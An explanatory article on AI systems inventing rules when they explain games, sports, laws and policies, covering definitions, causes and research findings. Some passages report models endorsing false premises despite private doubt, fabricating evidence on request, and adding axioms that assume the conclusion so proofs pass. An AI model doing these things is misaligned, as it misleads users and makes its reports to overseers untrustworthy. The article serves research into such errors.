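# Invented rules in AI explanations of sports, games and procedures

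## What counts as an invented rule?

An invented rule is a rule that an AI system states or assumes when it explains a sport, game or procedure, but that the governing text neither contains nor implies. That text may be a rulebook, a law, a company's policy or a manual. Invented rules are a problem mainly because they tend to sound reasonable, and people who need to ask about the rules seldom know them well enough to spot an invented one.

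In *Hallucinations are not the same as errors*, a May 2025 post on Seth's Blog, the author Seth Godin reported asking an AI system about obsolete card games and getting a 1,000-word essay on Lansquenet. In this gambling game, a banker turns up one card for the table and one for the bank, then keeps dealing until a new card matches either. Godin wrote that everything in the essay was invented, including the rules and the betting advice. This is an anecdote, and he named neither the system nor the false rules. Any description of Lansquenet would expose such an essay, but a single false rule among true ones is harder to catch. *Clear, Detailed, And Wrong* (2023), a Daily Illuminator post on the website of the company that publishes the card game Munchkin, gives an early example. A player asked ChatGPT five questions about the game and got five wrong answers. In one of them, ChatGPT let players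 call an extra helper into combat and made up card text to support this.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) defines a language model broadly, as a program for tasks whose input or output is sentences in ordinary language. Large models learn from an enormous amount of text, called training data, and what they retain is their prior knowledge. The prompt is whatever someone gives the model when asking, which may include the whole rulebook. An agent is a model that acts over many steps, through software tools or moves in a game, and sees the results. Hallucination is the usual word for what happened to Godin. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes hallucinations as "overconfident, plausible falsehoods" and treats them as a special case of error.

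### A game with two rules

A game might have a two-sentence rulebook: "Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile. Whoever takes the last stone wins."

While at least two stones remain, the set of legal moves is {1, 2}. Suppose a model explains the rules correctly but adds that you may not take two stones twice in a row. Under that added rule, the set shrinks to {1} for a player who took two last turn.

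The false rule adds only one sentence, but it can turn a winning position into a losing one. With five stones on the table, the player to move wins under the real rules by taking two. Three remain, and whether the opponent takes one or two, the player can take the rest. Under the false rule, this opening loses because the opponent takes one, the player may take only one of the remaining two, and the opponent takes the last. Opening with one stone also loses. The opponent takes one, leaving three, and whatever the player takes, the opponent can take the rest.

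The no-repeat rule is an invented restriction, because it forbids something the rulebook doesn't forbid. An invented permission allows something the rulebook forbids, such as "a player may pass", which enlarges the set of moves to {0, 1, 2}. A model can also invent a step, such as "announce your number before you touch the pile". This doesn't change the set of moves, but it adds a duty, so it counts as a restriction. Or a model can invent a penalty, such as losing a turn for touching a stone without taking it. An invented penalty usually implies a restriction, because there has to be something to punish. Invented steps and penalties matter more in office procedures than in games. For example, someone who is told that a refund requires a form that doesn't exist may give up on the refund.

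Invented restrictions also turn up in computer code. For *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026), researchers had models write programs to solve planning puzzles, including the travelling purchaser problem, in which a buyer has to collect goods from various cities at the lowest cost. The buyer doesn't have to visit every city, but GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 both added that requirement, apparently from a more familiar routing problem. The researchers audited the failures on this puzzle and traced half to the added requirement and half to a real constraint that the models had left out, so either mistake can produce what looks like the same failure.

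### Neighbouring errors

Several other mistakes resemble invention, and studies often count them together with it. The stone game shows the differences.

| Error | What happens | In the stone game |
|---|---|---|
| Invented rule | The model adds a rule with no basis in the text | "You may not take two twice running" |
| Omitted rule | The model leaves out a real rule or fails to apply it | The explanation never mentions how to win |
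| Distorted rule | The model gives a real rule a wrong number, condition or exception | "Take one, two or three stones" |
| True rule wrongly applied | The model has the rule right and the case wrong | The model states both rules, then names the wrong player as winner |
| Lost track of the state | The model has the rules right and the position wrong | The model proposes taking two when one stone is left |

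Models often omit rules even when they are given all of them. In one case from *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026), a test built on made-up creatures and objects, a big fox starts with seven "ashen frosts". Being in a celestial garden makes it starve, starving makes it lose three "forbidden voids", and it loses two frosts for each void lost, so it should have 7 − 3 × 2 = 1 frost left. The model answered seven, applying the rule about what a fox starts with and omitting the others. *RuleTrek* (2026), a test of agents that must find which rules apply to a complicated situation, has examples of omission from tax and cybersecurity. In its game tasks, models instead distorted the rules by merging the movement rules for different travel paces into one, although each had its own conditions.

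People will disagree most about where to draw the line between a distorted rule and an invented one. "Take one, two or three stones" permits a forbidden move, so it could be counted as invented. A workable convention is to call a false rule distorted if it is recognisably based on a real one.

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*. They showed models short records of play from chess, poker, dice and blackjack games with secretly altered rules, and asked them to work out the rules. In one blackjack variant, a pair of different suits loses automatically, and a model concluded that any pair loses. That answer is a real rule with one condition missing. The researchers used "hallucinated rule" only for fabricated constraints with no support in the record of play, and "overgeneralization" for cases where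 a model stretches a few examples too far. Hallucinated rules made up between 11% and 26% of the failures they classified, depending on the game and the model. Because these are shares of failures, and the models had no rulebook to read, the figures don't show how often a model invents rules when explaining a text.

Losing track of the state is different from inventing a rule, because the model may have every rule right. *TopoBench* (2026), a set of grid puzzles, defines it as a claimed board that no longer matches the cumulative effect of the model's own moves. The distinction affects error counts. In *Rule Synergy Analysis using LLMs* (2025), a study of how pairs of cards interact, models sometimes treated a card they had already played as still in hand, which created restrictions and benefits that the real game would not have. The study classes this as a "rule error", but in the table's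 terms it is a lost state that led to the false restrictions.

A move alone often doesn't show whether a model invented a rule or misapplied a real one. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) reports that models proposed diagonal moves in a game that allows only the four cardinal directions. The researchers suspect the models made this mistake because the game's description defines "adjacent" in one place and uses it in another. If so, the models misapplied a real rule rather than inventing one that permits diagonal moves. A written explanation is easier to classify than a move because it states the false rule.

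A bad move need not involve a false rule. With five stones, taking one is legal but loses against good play. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) would call that a planning error, because the model has a correct picture of the world but chooses badly.

### The closed-world reading

To call a rule invented, someone has to show that it is absent from the rules, which is hard to do. The stone rulebook contains no sentence allowing a player to take two stones twice in a row, so a reader could suppose that the no-repeat rule exists and the author forgot to write it down.

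The closed-world reading settles this by excluding from the rules anything that readers cannot derive from the text. It comes from database theory, where Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, described systems that assume a fact is false if they cannot prove it. People read an airline's timetable the same way, assuming that a flight does not exist if it is not listed. Applied to the stones, the reading rules out both false permissions and false restrictions. The two sentences do not imply that taking three is legal or that repeating a two is banned, so taking three is not legal and there is no ban on repeating a two.

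A strict closed-world reading, which treats whatever a text doesn't state as false, works badly for ordinary rulebooks because their writers leave out what every reader knows. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, illustrated this with an old puzzle in *Missionaries and Cannibals*. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone proposes walking upstream to a bridge and, when told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, replies that it doesn't rule one out either. A strict closed-world reading excludes the bridge, but it also excludes the oars, which the puzzle doesn't mention. People exclude the bridge and keep the oars without noticing. McCarthy wanted a form of logic that would do the same by assuming that nothing relevant exists beyond what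 follows from the text and common sense. He cautioned that this assumption is a convention among puzzle-solvers but would only be a guess for someone at a real river. For someone reading a company manual, it is also closer to a guess.

Games also depend on unstated rules. Sniderman, in *Unwritten Rules* (1999), observed that the usual rules of tic-tac-toe set no time limit, so a player about to lose could refuse to move. The stone game has the same gap, since a player who faces three stones, a lost position, could wait forever. Everyone understands that this isn't allowed. Sniderman argued that no rulebook could close every such gap, because a rule requiring moves "within a reasonable time" leaves open what is reasonable, and a fixed limit needs exceptions for telephone calls and fire alarms.

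This is why the definition includes the words "nor implies". A stated rule is invented when it does not follow from the governing text combined with the background knowledge that any competent player brings to it. Nearly all the room for dispute is in what counts as background knowledge. If nothing counts, then even "you must move eventually" is an invention, which is silly. But if background knowledge includes everything plausible, no rule is invented, because invented rules are plausible. A fair test is whether two strangers who had read the same rulebook would both take the point for granted. They would agree that you can't stall forever, but they would not both arrive at the no-repeat rule.

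*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested models on logic puzzles. The models had to turn short English premises into formal axioms and then prove a conclusion from those axioms alone. GPT-5 sometimes added an axiom while writing the proof. The researchers had another model sort 105 of these additions. It classed 59 as assuming the conclusion, 17 as common-sense knowledge that the premises left unstated, and 13 as having no basis in the premises or in common sense. These are added premises rather than rules of a game, but the groups of 17 and 13 fall on opposite sides of the line around K, and Kim and colleagues consider both more ambiguous than the rest.

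A related habit is silent correction, in which a model acts as if a missing rule were there and does not mention it. According to the game-playing study that reported the diagonal moves, the writer of a farming game's description had left out two rules, so players who buy or grow one item lose any different goods they already hold. Models corrected the oversight without being asked. The correction was sensible, but their output was still wrong because the game is playable as written.

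### Which text governs?

The definition also needs a settled T. Association football should be the easy case, since a single body, the International Football Association Board (IFAB), keeps its Laws. According to IFAB's *Notes on the Laws*, the same Laws apply to every match worldwide, and nobody may change them without the board's permission.

Whether a rule counts as invented can also depend on the edition of the rulebook. Under IFAB's *Law changes 2026/27* (2026), a team that delays a throw-in or goal kick can face a visual five-second countdown. If it runs out, the opponents get the throw-in, or a corner if the delay was at a goal kick. A model that described this rule a season earlier would have been inventing it, but a model that denies it now because its training data are older is omitting a real rule. A model may also state an abolished rule as current, which is wrong under today's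 text but was once correct. It would help to count abolished rules separately from other inventions, since a newer rulebook corrects these errors but may do little for the rest.

Rules can differ between competitions even within one season. IFAB's *Additional changes to the Laws of the Game 2026/27* (2026), a circular dated 19 May, lets competitions choose whether to adopt a change aimed at players who cover their mouths to hide abuse of an opponent. The same statement about that offence can therefore be accurate for one league and invented for another. The rules for a match are the Laws plus any options its competition has adopted.

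Most games have no such board. Many families pay out a cash jackpot on Monopoly's Free Parking space, which is not in the printed rules, but those families are not playing wrongly. A model is right to call the jackpot a common house rule, but if it presents the jackpot as the official rule, it has invented a rule or repeated someone else's invention. An answer about Lansquenet can only be checked against the printed description that the person asking has in mind. Games with more than one set of rules need the same care. A question about "football" may refer to soccer or American football, and an answer about the wrong sport gives real rules that don't apply. The stone game also has a version in which whoever takes the last stone loses.

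Some rules leave room for interpretation. IFAB's *Law 5 The Referee* (2026) bases decisions on the opinion of the referee, who has discretion within the framework of the Laws. IFAB's *Laws of the Game 2026/27* (2026) acknowledges that the Laws cannot deal with every situation, and asks referees to fill the gaps by considering what "football" would want or expect. Guidance that the governing body publishes is best treated as part of the text, but one referee's decision is not a general rule, and a model that presents it as one has invented a rule. Where the text leaves a matter open, an accurate answer acknowledges this and may include a guess at how an official would decide, but presenting that guess as a rule is also invention.

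Simplifying a rule is usually harmless. IFAB's own *Football Rules* (2026) shortens the Laws and puts them in plainer language for people who watch, play or report on the game. Leaving something out does harm when it changes what a player may do in a situation the listener is likely to meet. "Players can't use their hands" is good enough for a spectator, but it is a distorted rule for a child about to play in goal, because it leaves out the exception for goalkeepers.

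### Contradicting the source and contradicting the world

Researchers usually sort hallucinations by what the output conflicts with. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, calls a hallucination intrinsic when the output is inconsistent with the material in the prompt, and extrinsic when it is inconsistent with the training data. It treats factuality, which is correctness as judged by an outside authority, as a separate matter. An invented rule may not be a hallucination under these definitions. If thousands of web pages describe Monopoly's Free Parking jackpot as official and a model repeats it, the output agrees with the training data, so *HalluLens* would count it as a factual error but not a hallucination. It is still an invented rule because it isn't in the printed rules.

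The scheme's categories also overlap when the rulebook is in the prompt. Bang and colleagues classify output as intrinsic hallucination if the prompt contradicts it or does not support it, yet they describe extrinsic hallucinations as claims that the prompt can neither support nor refute. The rule "Announce your number before you touch the pile" fits both descriptions, because the two sentences of the stone rulebook neither support nor refute it.

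Liu and colleagues' definition handles this better because it requires the evaluator to state the assumptions first. The evaluator specifies a reference world W (the possible states, the history so far and the rules), which part of W the model can see, and a policy P for settling conflicts between sources. Each claim in an output is then true, false or unknown, and the output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. On an open reading of the stone rulebook, the announcement rule is unknown, so a model that states it has not hallucinated. If W also includes the assumption that the rulebook is complete except for common sense, the claim is false. A study that doesn't state this added assumption, the closed-world reading, leaves open whether its invented rules are errors.

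The policy P matters when a supplied text differs from the familiar game. Suppose the prompt contains a version in which whoever takes the last stone loses, but the model explains that whoever takes it wins. If the supplied text takes precedence, as it should, the claim is false, even though it is true of the version the model learned in training.

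## Why would a model state a rule that no rulebook contains?

When a model invents a rule, it answers when it should decline or hedge, and it picks up false content from somewhere. It may answer because guessing is rewarded, a name is familiar or the question is leading. The false content may come from similar games, house rules or the usual layout of a rulebook. Most of the evidence concerns birthdays, medical terms and other facts that aren't rules, and the few tests that involve rules come from law. None of the experiments below used the rulebook of a sport or board game, so all of these causes are inferences when applied to sports and board games.

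### Rare facts and rewarded guessing

The most developed explanation is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which Adam Kalai and three co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, released in September 2025. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revised the argument for *Nature*. The argument covers both pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, and post-training, in which the developer adjusts the model to give better answers.

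Pretraining produces errors even if the text contains none. To see why, take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and try to sort it. A language model can do the sorting, because it gives every statement a probability, and one can accept the statements above a cut-off and reject the rest. A model that sorts badly is giving too much probability to false statements, so it will also generate some of them. Kalai and colleagues prove that

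error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, and |V|/|E| is small when there are many ways to be wrong.

Sorting is easy where there is a pattern, as in spelling. A stranger's birthday has no pattern, so a model that never saw the date cannot work it out. To estimate how often this happens, the researchers use Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but the text it imitates usually gives a date.

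A small league's limit on substitutes, printed once in a PDF, is much like a birthday, because a model can't work it out from a pattern. Most of the league's other rules do follow a pattern the model can learn, since leagues copy them from a parent code. The risk is in the local exceptions, and even there the theorem's guarantee is weaker than it seems. The full version subtracts 2/|E|, where |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions allows, along with terms that shrink as the training text grows. With 364 wrong dates, 2/|E| is about half a percentage point. If a limit on substitutes has ten plausible values, nine of them wrong, it is about 22 points, which is more than the 20% it is subtracted from. For a yes-or-no rule, there is no guarantee either. Models may still get such rules wrong, but this theorem doesn't show that they must.

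Rarity can't fully explain invented rules either. Kalai and colleagues point out that academics publicise their papers widely, so references should seldom appear only once in training data, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. They suggest that a neural network stores such details less reliably than a database would. The same weakness could affect the rules of a popular game, no matter how many pages repeat them.

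The nearest evidence on actual rules comes from *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on 38 works of Islamic law, favouring texts seldom discussed online. Some questions asked for an exact list, such as the conditions of a valid contract. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on these, with 56% correct, and Llama 3.1 8B did worst, with 3%. On questions about the reasoning behind a ruling, the same two models scored 78% and 29%. One would expect this pattern if models lack exact wording that is seldom repeated. But the researchers didn't count how often each rule appears in training text, and they marked every incorrect answer as a hallucination, so their hallucination rates include omitted and distorted rules as well as invented ones.

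Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers this way.

The proposed remedy is to charge for mistakes and state the charge in the question. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, for some threshold t between 0 and 1. A model that is right with probability p expects to score

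p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and pt cancels from both sides, leaving p > t. So the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

Suppose someone asks how many substitutes a team may name in an obscure county league. The model's best guess is five, with 60% confidence.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for "five" | Better choice |
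|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.60 − 1.20 = −0.60 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.60 − 3.60 = −3.00 | Decline |

The 2025 paper prints the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3, and the *Nature* version uses 3. Most benchmarks work like the top row, where even a guess with 5% confidence scores better on average than declining to answer. Someone about to fill in a team sheet would probably prefer one of the lower rows.

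The *Nature* version includes an experiment on 4,326 factual questions. The researchers had each of four models answer twice and decline if its two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this lowered accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer judging by accuracy would reject the change. With a one-point penalty for mistakes, the change raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28. The researchers also stated the penalty in the prompt. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the double check, which is worse than declining every question.

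Simple arithmetic shows that tests reward guessing. The claim that they cause models to guess is more of an inference, because Kalai and colleagues didn't train otherwise identical models under the two scoring schemes and compare them. None of this work used questions about rules.

### Similar games, old editions and house rules

When a model guesses at a rule, it may use one from a similar but better-known sport, game or procedure. A rugby union side has 15 players and a rugby league side has 13, so a model that confuses the two might give 15 as the number for league.

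Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the general form of this mistake in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. Overshadowing happens when well-known facts displace lesser-known ones that share most of their wording. In the rugby case, the questions "How many players are in a rugby union team?" and "How many players are in a rugby league team?" differ by one word. If the model puts too little weight on that word, it gives the more common answer to both questions.

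Their measure, R, divides the rate of the wrong answer on the less-known question by the rate of the same answer on the well-known one, where it is right. If a model answers 15 to 90% of union questions and to 27% of league questions, R is 0.27/0.90 = 0.3. The researchers expected R to depend on three things:

- P, the relative popularity, which is the number of training statements about the well-known fact divided by the number about the other. Ten statements about union for each one about league gives P = 10.
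- L, the relative length, which is the length of the whole question divided by the length of the distinguishing part. Counting words, the league question has nine and "league" is one of them, so L = 9.
- S, the size of the model.

To control these exactly, the researchers trained models from scratch on artificial sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that models process). They varied one quantity at a time, with P and L running up to 100 and models ranging from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. The training data contained no false statements, yet the models still mixed the facts up, and R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each quantity. For popularity the fitted law is

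R(P) = α log(P/P_c)

where α and P_c are constants, and the laws for L and S have the same form. Going from P = 2 to P = 20 therefore adds as much error as going from 5 to 50. Larger models overshadowed more, which the researchers attribute to their stronger tendency to compress what they learn into general patterns.

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned existing models on made-up facts in ordinary English about things like times, places and logical order. The law fitted to the random tokens predicted the error rates with an average relative error of 8.0%, which is like predicting 27% when the true rate is 25%. That is impressive, but the line can't continue forever, because R has a ceiling near 1. They also couldn't measure P for leading commercial models, whose training text is secret.

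The evidence here consists only of examples. In one, GPT-4o was asked about putting a dead cat into Schrödinger's box, the physics thought experiment in which a cat's survival is left to chance. It correctly gave the cat no chance of being alive. When the question described the rest of the apparatus at length and used only the word "dead" to indicate the cat's condition, GPT-4o answered 50%. A long question about a variant game has the same structure when a single word states the crucial exception.

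An overshadowed fact may still be in the model. Zhang and colleagues try to recover it by finding the neglected word and subtracting the answer the model would give without it. On NQ-Swap, a test in which the prompt supplies a fact that conflicts with the model's prior knowledge, this raised Llama 2's exact-match score from 8.5% to 26.8%. The test resembles reading an unfamiliar rulebook for a familiar game. Even the improved score is low, though Llama 2 is an old model.

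This work did not include tests on rulebooks, but some invented rules look like overshadowing, such as the claim that the travelling purchaser must visit every city. Models can also mix up editions of a game. An agent playing an early Pokémon game looked for a tea that only the remake requires. After a rule change, pages describing the old rule outnumber those describing the new one because they have accumulated for years. If the logarithmic law applied here, the error would fade slowly, because cutting the ratio of old pages to new ones from 100 to 10 would help only as much as cutting it from 10 to 1.

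House rules are a different problem because the false rule is in the training text, attached to the right game. Monopoly's Free Parking jackpot contradicts the standard Parker Brothers rules, which describe the space as a resting place and rule out any money, property or reward for landing there. If a model states the jackpot as an official rule, that is an invented permission, which the model probably learned from people who believed it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists this kind of error under "garbage in, garbage out".

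Penalizing wrong answers wouldn't help much with house rules. A model that has often read about the jackpot might reasonably be 95% confident in it. At t = 0.9, where a wrong answer loses 9 points, its expected score for answering would still be 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it would give the wrong answer. How often models present house rules as official ones is an open question, but it should be easy to study.

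### Familiar names

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced the computations inside the company's lightweight model Claude 3.5 Haiku to find out why models sometimes decline to answer. They found that the model declines by default, because a group of internal features pushes it towards "I don't know" unless other features, which become active when a name is familiar, suppress that group.

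Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, illustrates this with two names. The model answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan because his name activates the familiar-name features, but it declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name that doesn't activate them. When the researchers switched on those features by hand, the model answered that Batkin plays chess. They think ordinary hallucinations can arise in the same way, when a name is familiar enough to suppress the model's default of declining but the model has learned little else about the person. In similar experiments on Gemma 2, a family of small Google models, researchers could make a model refuse questions about well-known subjects or make up details about unknown ones.

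If this applies to games, the worst cases should be games like Lansquenet, whose name appears in novels and histories of gambling far more often than its rules do. Chess and games that nobody has heard of should cause fewer problems. This prediction is extrapolated from how one small model from before 2025 handled questions about people.

Some evidence doesn't fit this explanation well. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built more than 60,000 nonexistent terms and names by recombining parts of real ones. The legal ones include "contempt bonis" and "reversion nullius". The researchers kept only those with no match in 2.6 trillion tokens of text, so the names should be extremely unfamiliar. Yet Gemma 3 12B supplied an answer 87% of the time when asked what such terms mean. Perhaps the familiar parts are enough to suppress the default of not answering. If so, models would also be prone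 to inventing answers about game variants, whose names usually consist of a famous game plus an adjective.

Jung and Gonen also compared made-up terms with real but rare ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the rate at which models declined to answer about made-up terms correlated strongly with the rate for rare terms (0.78) and much less with the rate for common ones (0.31). So a model may treat a real but obscure game much as it treats an imaginary one. The rare terms were medical and scientific, because too few of the legal ones were rare enough to use.

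### The usual shape of a rulebook

Rulebooks are formulaic. They give the number of players, the setup, the order of play, the scoring, what happens in a tie and the penalties for breaking the rules. A model that has learned this layout could write a tie-break section for a game with no tie-break rule, because that section usually comes next. Company policies are formulaic too, which may be why a support bot for the code editor Cursor produced a login policy that sounded normal but didn't exist.

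This explanation is plausible but nearly untested. The closest evidence comes from *Know Your Limits* (2026), in which models judged whether a legal conclusion followed from given premises. Across all the models and methods, the most common mistake was to accept a conclusion that the premises left open, which suggests that the models were supplying the missing assumptions. Programs that reasoned by formal logic often found instead that nothing followed, because some obvious constraint was missing. The human annotators also disagreed mostly about whether a conclusion followed or remained open, so some of the models' mistakes may be defensible readings. Silent correction in formal games fills gaps in a similar way.

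Elmahjub and colleagues give a more direct example. One of their questions asked for the jurist Abu Hanifa's eight conditions for *salam*, a sale in which the buyer pays now for goods to be delivered later. According to the manual they used, he required the contract to specify only six things: the type, variety, description and quantity of the goods, the due date, and the amount of the payment. Llama 4 Maverick listed eight. It got the first five right, left out the amount of the payment, and added immediate payment, presence of the price and the seller's ability to deliver.

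These additions aren't equally bad. "Immediate payment" is based on a real rule, since the manual requires the seller to take the payment before the parties separate, though not as one of the six. The ability to deliver is more likely an invented rule, at least if this manual is the governing text. The model ended by recommending a check against the legal sources, but it filled all eight places in the list without questioning the number.

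### Questions that assume a rule

The *salam* question also contained a false presupposition, meaning that it took something untrue for granted. So does "Why is it offside to receive the ball directly from a throw-in?", because association football has no such rule. The helpful reply rejects the premise. A model that instead explains the reasoning behind the ban has invented a restriction that the question suggested. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) notes that a presupposition presents its content as shared knowledge, which draws attention away from whether it is true.

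Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) ran a large controlled test of this in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*. They turned each of about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into five queries of increasing strength. For example, the weakest query would ask neutrally whether a player can be offside from a throw-in. The second would voice a suspicion that this is so, the third would take the rule for granted and ask about the evidence, the fourth would request an article supporting it, and the fifth would demand one with citations.

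Models agreed more often as the wording grew stronger, whether the claim was true or false. Models that reason step by step before answering did a little better overall, but they still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims when averaged over the five strengths, and 37% to 70% at the strongest level. This is good evidence that wording matters, because the claim stays the same while the wording changes. However, the two strongest levels also change the task from answering a question to writing a persuasive piece, so some of the increase may be obedience to the request.

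The researchers read 240 cases in which two reasoning models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed doubt in its reasoning but supported the claim anyway. In about 12%, the model fabricated evidence, almost always in response to one of the two kinds of writing request. A model asked for an article on why a move is illegal might similarly make up a law number.

When Jung and Gonen asked Gemini 3.6 Flash whether a made-up term existed, it treated the term as real 6.32% of the time. When they asked what the term meant, the rate rose to 41.60%. Asking when the term originated also presupposes that it exists, but the rate for that question was only 14.06%. The researchers suggest that open-ended questions leave room for more plausible answers than questions about dates do. If so, "Explain the penalty for stalling" should be more likely to produce an invented rule than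 "How many minutes is the penalty for stalling?", although both assume the penalty exists.

The evidence from law is weaker than the main percentages suggest. Elmahjub and colleagues report that six of their nine models accepted more than 40% of false premises, and the worst accepted 86%. But the test had only 51 such questions, and 45 of them misstated the author, period or school of a book. The other six concerned conditions, including one that falsely required four male witnesses for a marriage and asked what happens if only three attend. Models that accepted more false premises also tended to score worse on the main test (a correlation of −0.87). This is at least as consistent with ignorance as with eagerness to please, since a model that never learned the right number can't correct a wrong one.

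How much this matters depends on how often people ask questions with false presuppositions. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) labelled 100 real questions from a collection of chatbot conversations and found false presuppositions in about 13%. They expect the share to be higher in fields such as medicine and law, where the people asking know less. The same may be true of questions about unfamiliar games.

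Teaching models to doubt the rules in a question can also lead them to deny real ones, which is no better for a player than inventing them. In Wang and colleagues' tests, methods that caught more false presuppositions also rejected more true ones. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash, working without outside sources, correctly rejected 93% of false presuppositions but accepted only 33% of true ones. If those rates held for 1,000 questions about rules, each with one presupposition, and 130 of the presuppositions were false, the model would catch about 121 false rules and deny about 583 real ones.

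### Telling the causes apart

Several causes can act at once. A leading question may prompt the model to answer, and the rule it states may come from a similar game. Researchers could still separate the causes by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the model repeats the false rule.

| Suspected cause | Change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing about a rare fact | Ask repeatedly, then state a cost for mistakes | The answers vary, and the model declines more as the cost rises |
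| Overshadowing | Delete the word that marks the variant | The answer barely changes, and it matches a real rule of the better-known game |
| House rule | Search the training text for the false rule | Many pages state it about this very game |
| Familiar name | Give the same description of the game under an unknown name | The model starts to decline |
| Shape of a rulebook | Ask for the rules with and without a heading such as "Ties" | The false rule appears only under the heading |
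| Presupposition | Ask "Is this forbidden?" instead of "Why is this forbidden?" | The false rule disappears |

An easy first test of whether a false rule has a source is to ask the model the same question several times. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a model that was asked for Kalai's birthday three times and gave three different dates, all wrong. A false rule that comes back in the same form every time is more likely to have a source, such as a house rule or a related game. This consistency isn't proof, since a model can also repeat a bad guess.

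Researchers can't search the training text of most commercial models, but they can search that of OLMo, an open model whose training collection, Dolma, is public. Zhang and colleagues used OLMo and Dolma to compare errors with how often facts appear, and Jung and Gonen searched Dolma to check that their terms didn't exist. Researchers could list common house rules for Monopoly and a few other games, check them against the printed rules, and count how often they appear in Dolma. This would show whether OLMo read its false rules or made them up.

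## How often do models invent rules when answering questions about a rulebook?

No study seems to have directly measured how often models invent rules. Most tests report the share of correct answers, but a wrong answer can also come from an omitted rule, an arithmetic mistake or a refusal. The closest measure comes from a test on artificial documents. When asked about things the documents didn't contain, the best model made up an answer about 1% of the time and a typical model about 25%.

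The rate probably also depends on whether the model has the rulebook in its prompt or is answering from memory, which requires having learned the rule in training. A model with the text still has to find the rule and apply it without adding anything.

### Answering from memory

*Let's Play Across Cultures* (2025) introduced CultSportQA, a set of sports questions in many languages with separate categories for history, rules and scenarios. GPT-4o did best among the large text models in every category, with GPT-3.5 close behind. Some of the best models' errors came from little-known sports such as quoits, in which players throw rings at a peg, as one would expect if models don't know rules they have seldom read. Others came from overlapping answer options, which are a fault in the questions.

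GPT-4o is now an old model, and two earlier sets of sports questions, SportQA and SPORTU, date from 2024. No widely used test of sports rules seems to have scores for current models, so judgments of how well they know the rules from memory are based mostly on impressions.

Newer scores would do little to show how often models invent rules if the questions were multiple choice. A model that picks from a list can choose a false rule that the test's writers made up, but it has no chance to invent one itself. *RefereeBench* (2026), in which models watch clips from 11 sports and answer questions about the officiating, is also multiple choice.

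Open questions are better, and *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), a study of training models against their own beliefs, describes a good way to write them. Each question must describe a specific situation in the words a fan or new player would use, and have one short answer under the current official rules. It must name the code if the rule differs between major codes, and it can't be about local variations. These requirements prevent most disputes about which text applies. But a short answer, such as a number or a ruling, leaves out the explanation, where an invented rule would be easiest to see.

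Even with open questions, a low score can mislead, because refusals lower accuracy as much as invented answers do. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on 26 questions about the winners of baseball, American football and tennis championships. The model got 23 wrong and declined to answer the other three, so its accuracy was zero even though it didn't make something up every time. Asked who won the men's French Open in 2023, it replied that Alexander Zverev had beaten Novak Djokovic in the final, although Djokovic won the title. These questions were about results rather than rules, and a model this small is a poor guide to what larger ones know.

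### New rules in the prompt

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, built CL-bench to test whether models can learn something new from a text and then use it. Experts prepared 500 texts, including the rules of new games, the laws of fictional countries and product manuals. They made up some of the material, altered some from existing sources, and chose some that was too obscure or recent for models to have learned. They also wrote 1,899 tasks and 31,607 yes-or-no grading criteria. GPT-5.1 grades the answers, and an answer solves a task only if it meets every criterion.

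The tasks depend on the texts. When the researchers removed the texts from 1,000 tasks, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of them. With the texts, ten leading models solved an average of 17.2% of all tasks, and GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%.

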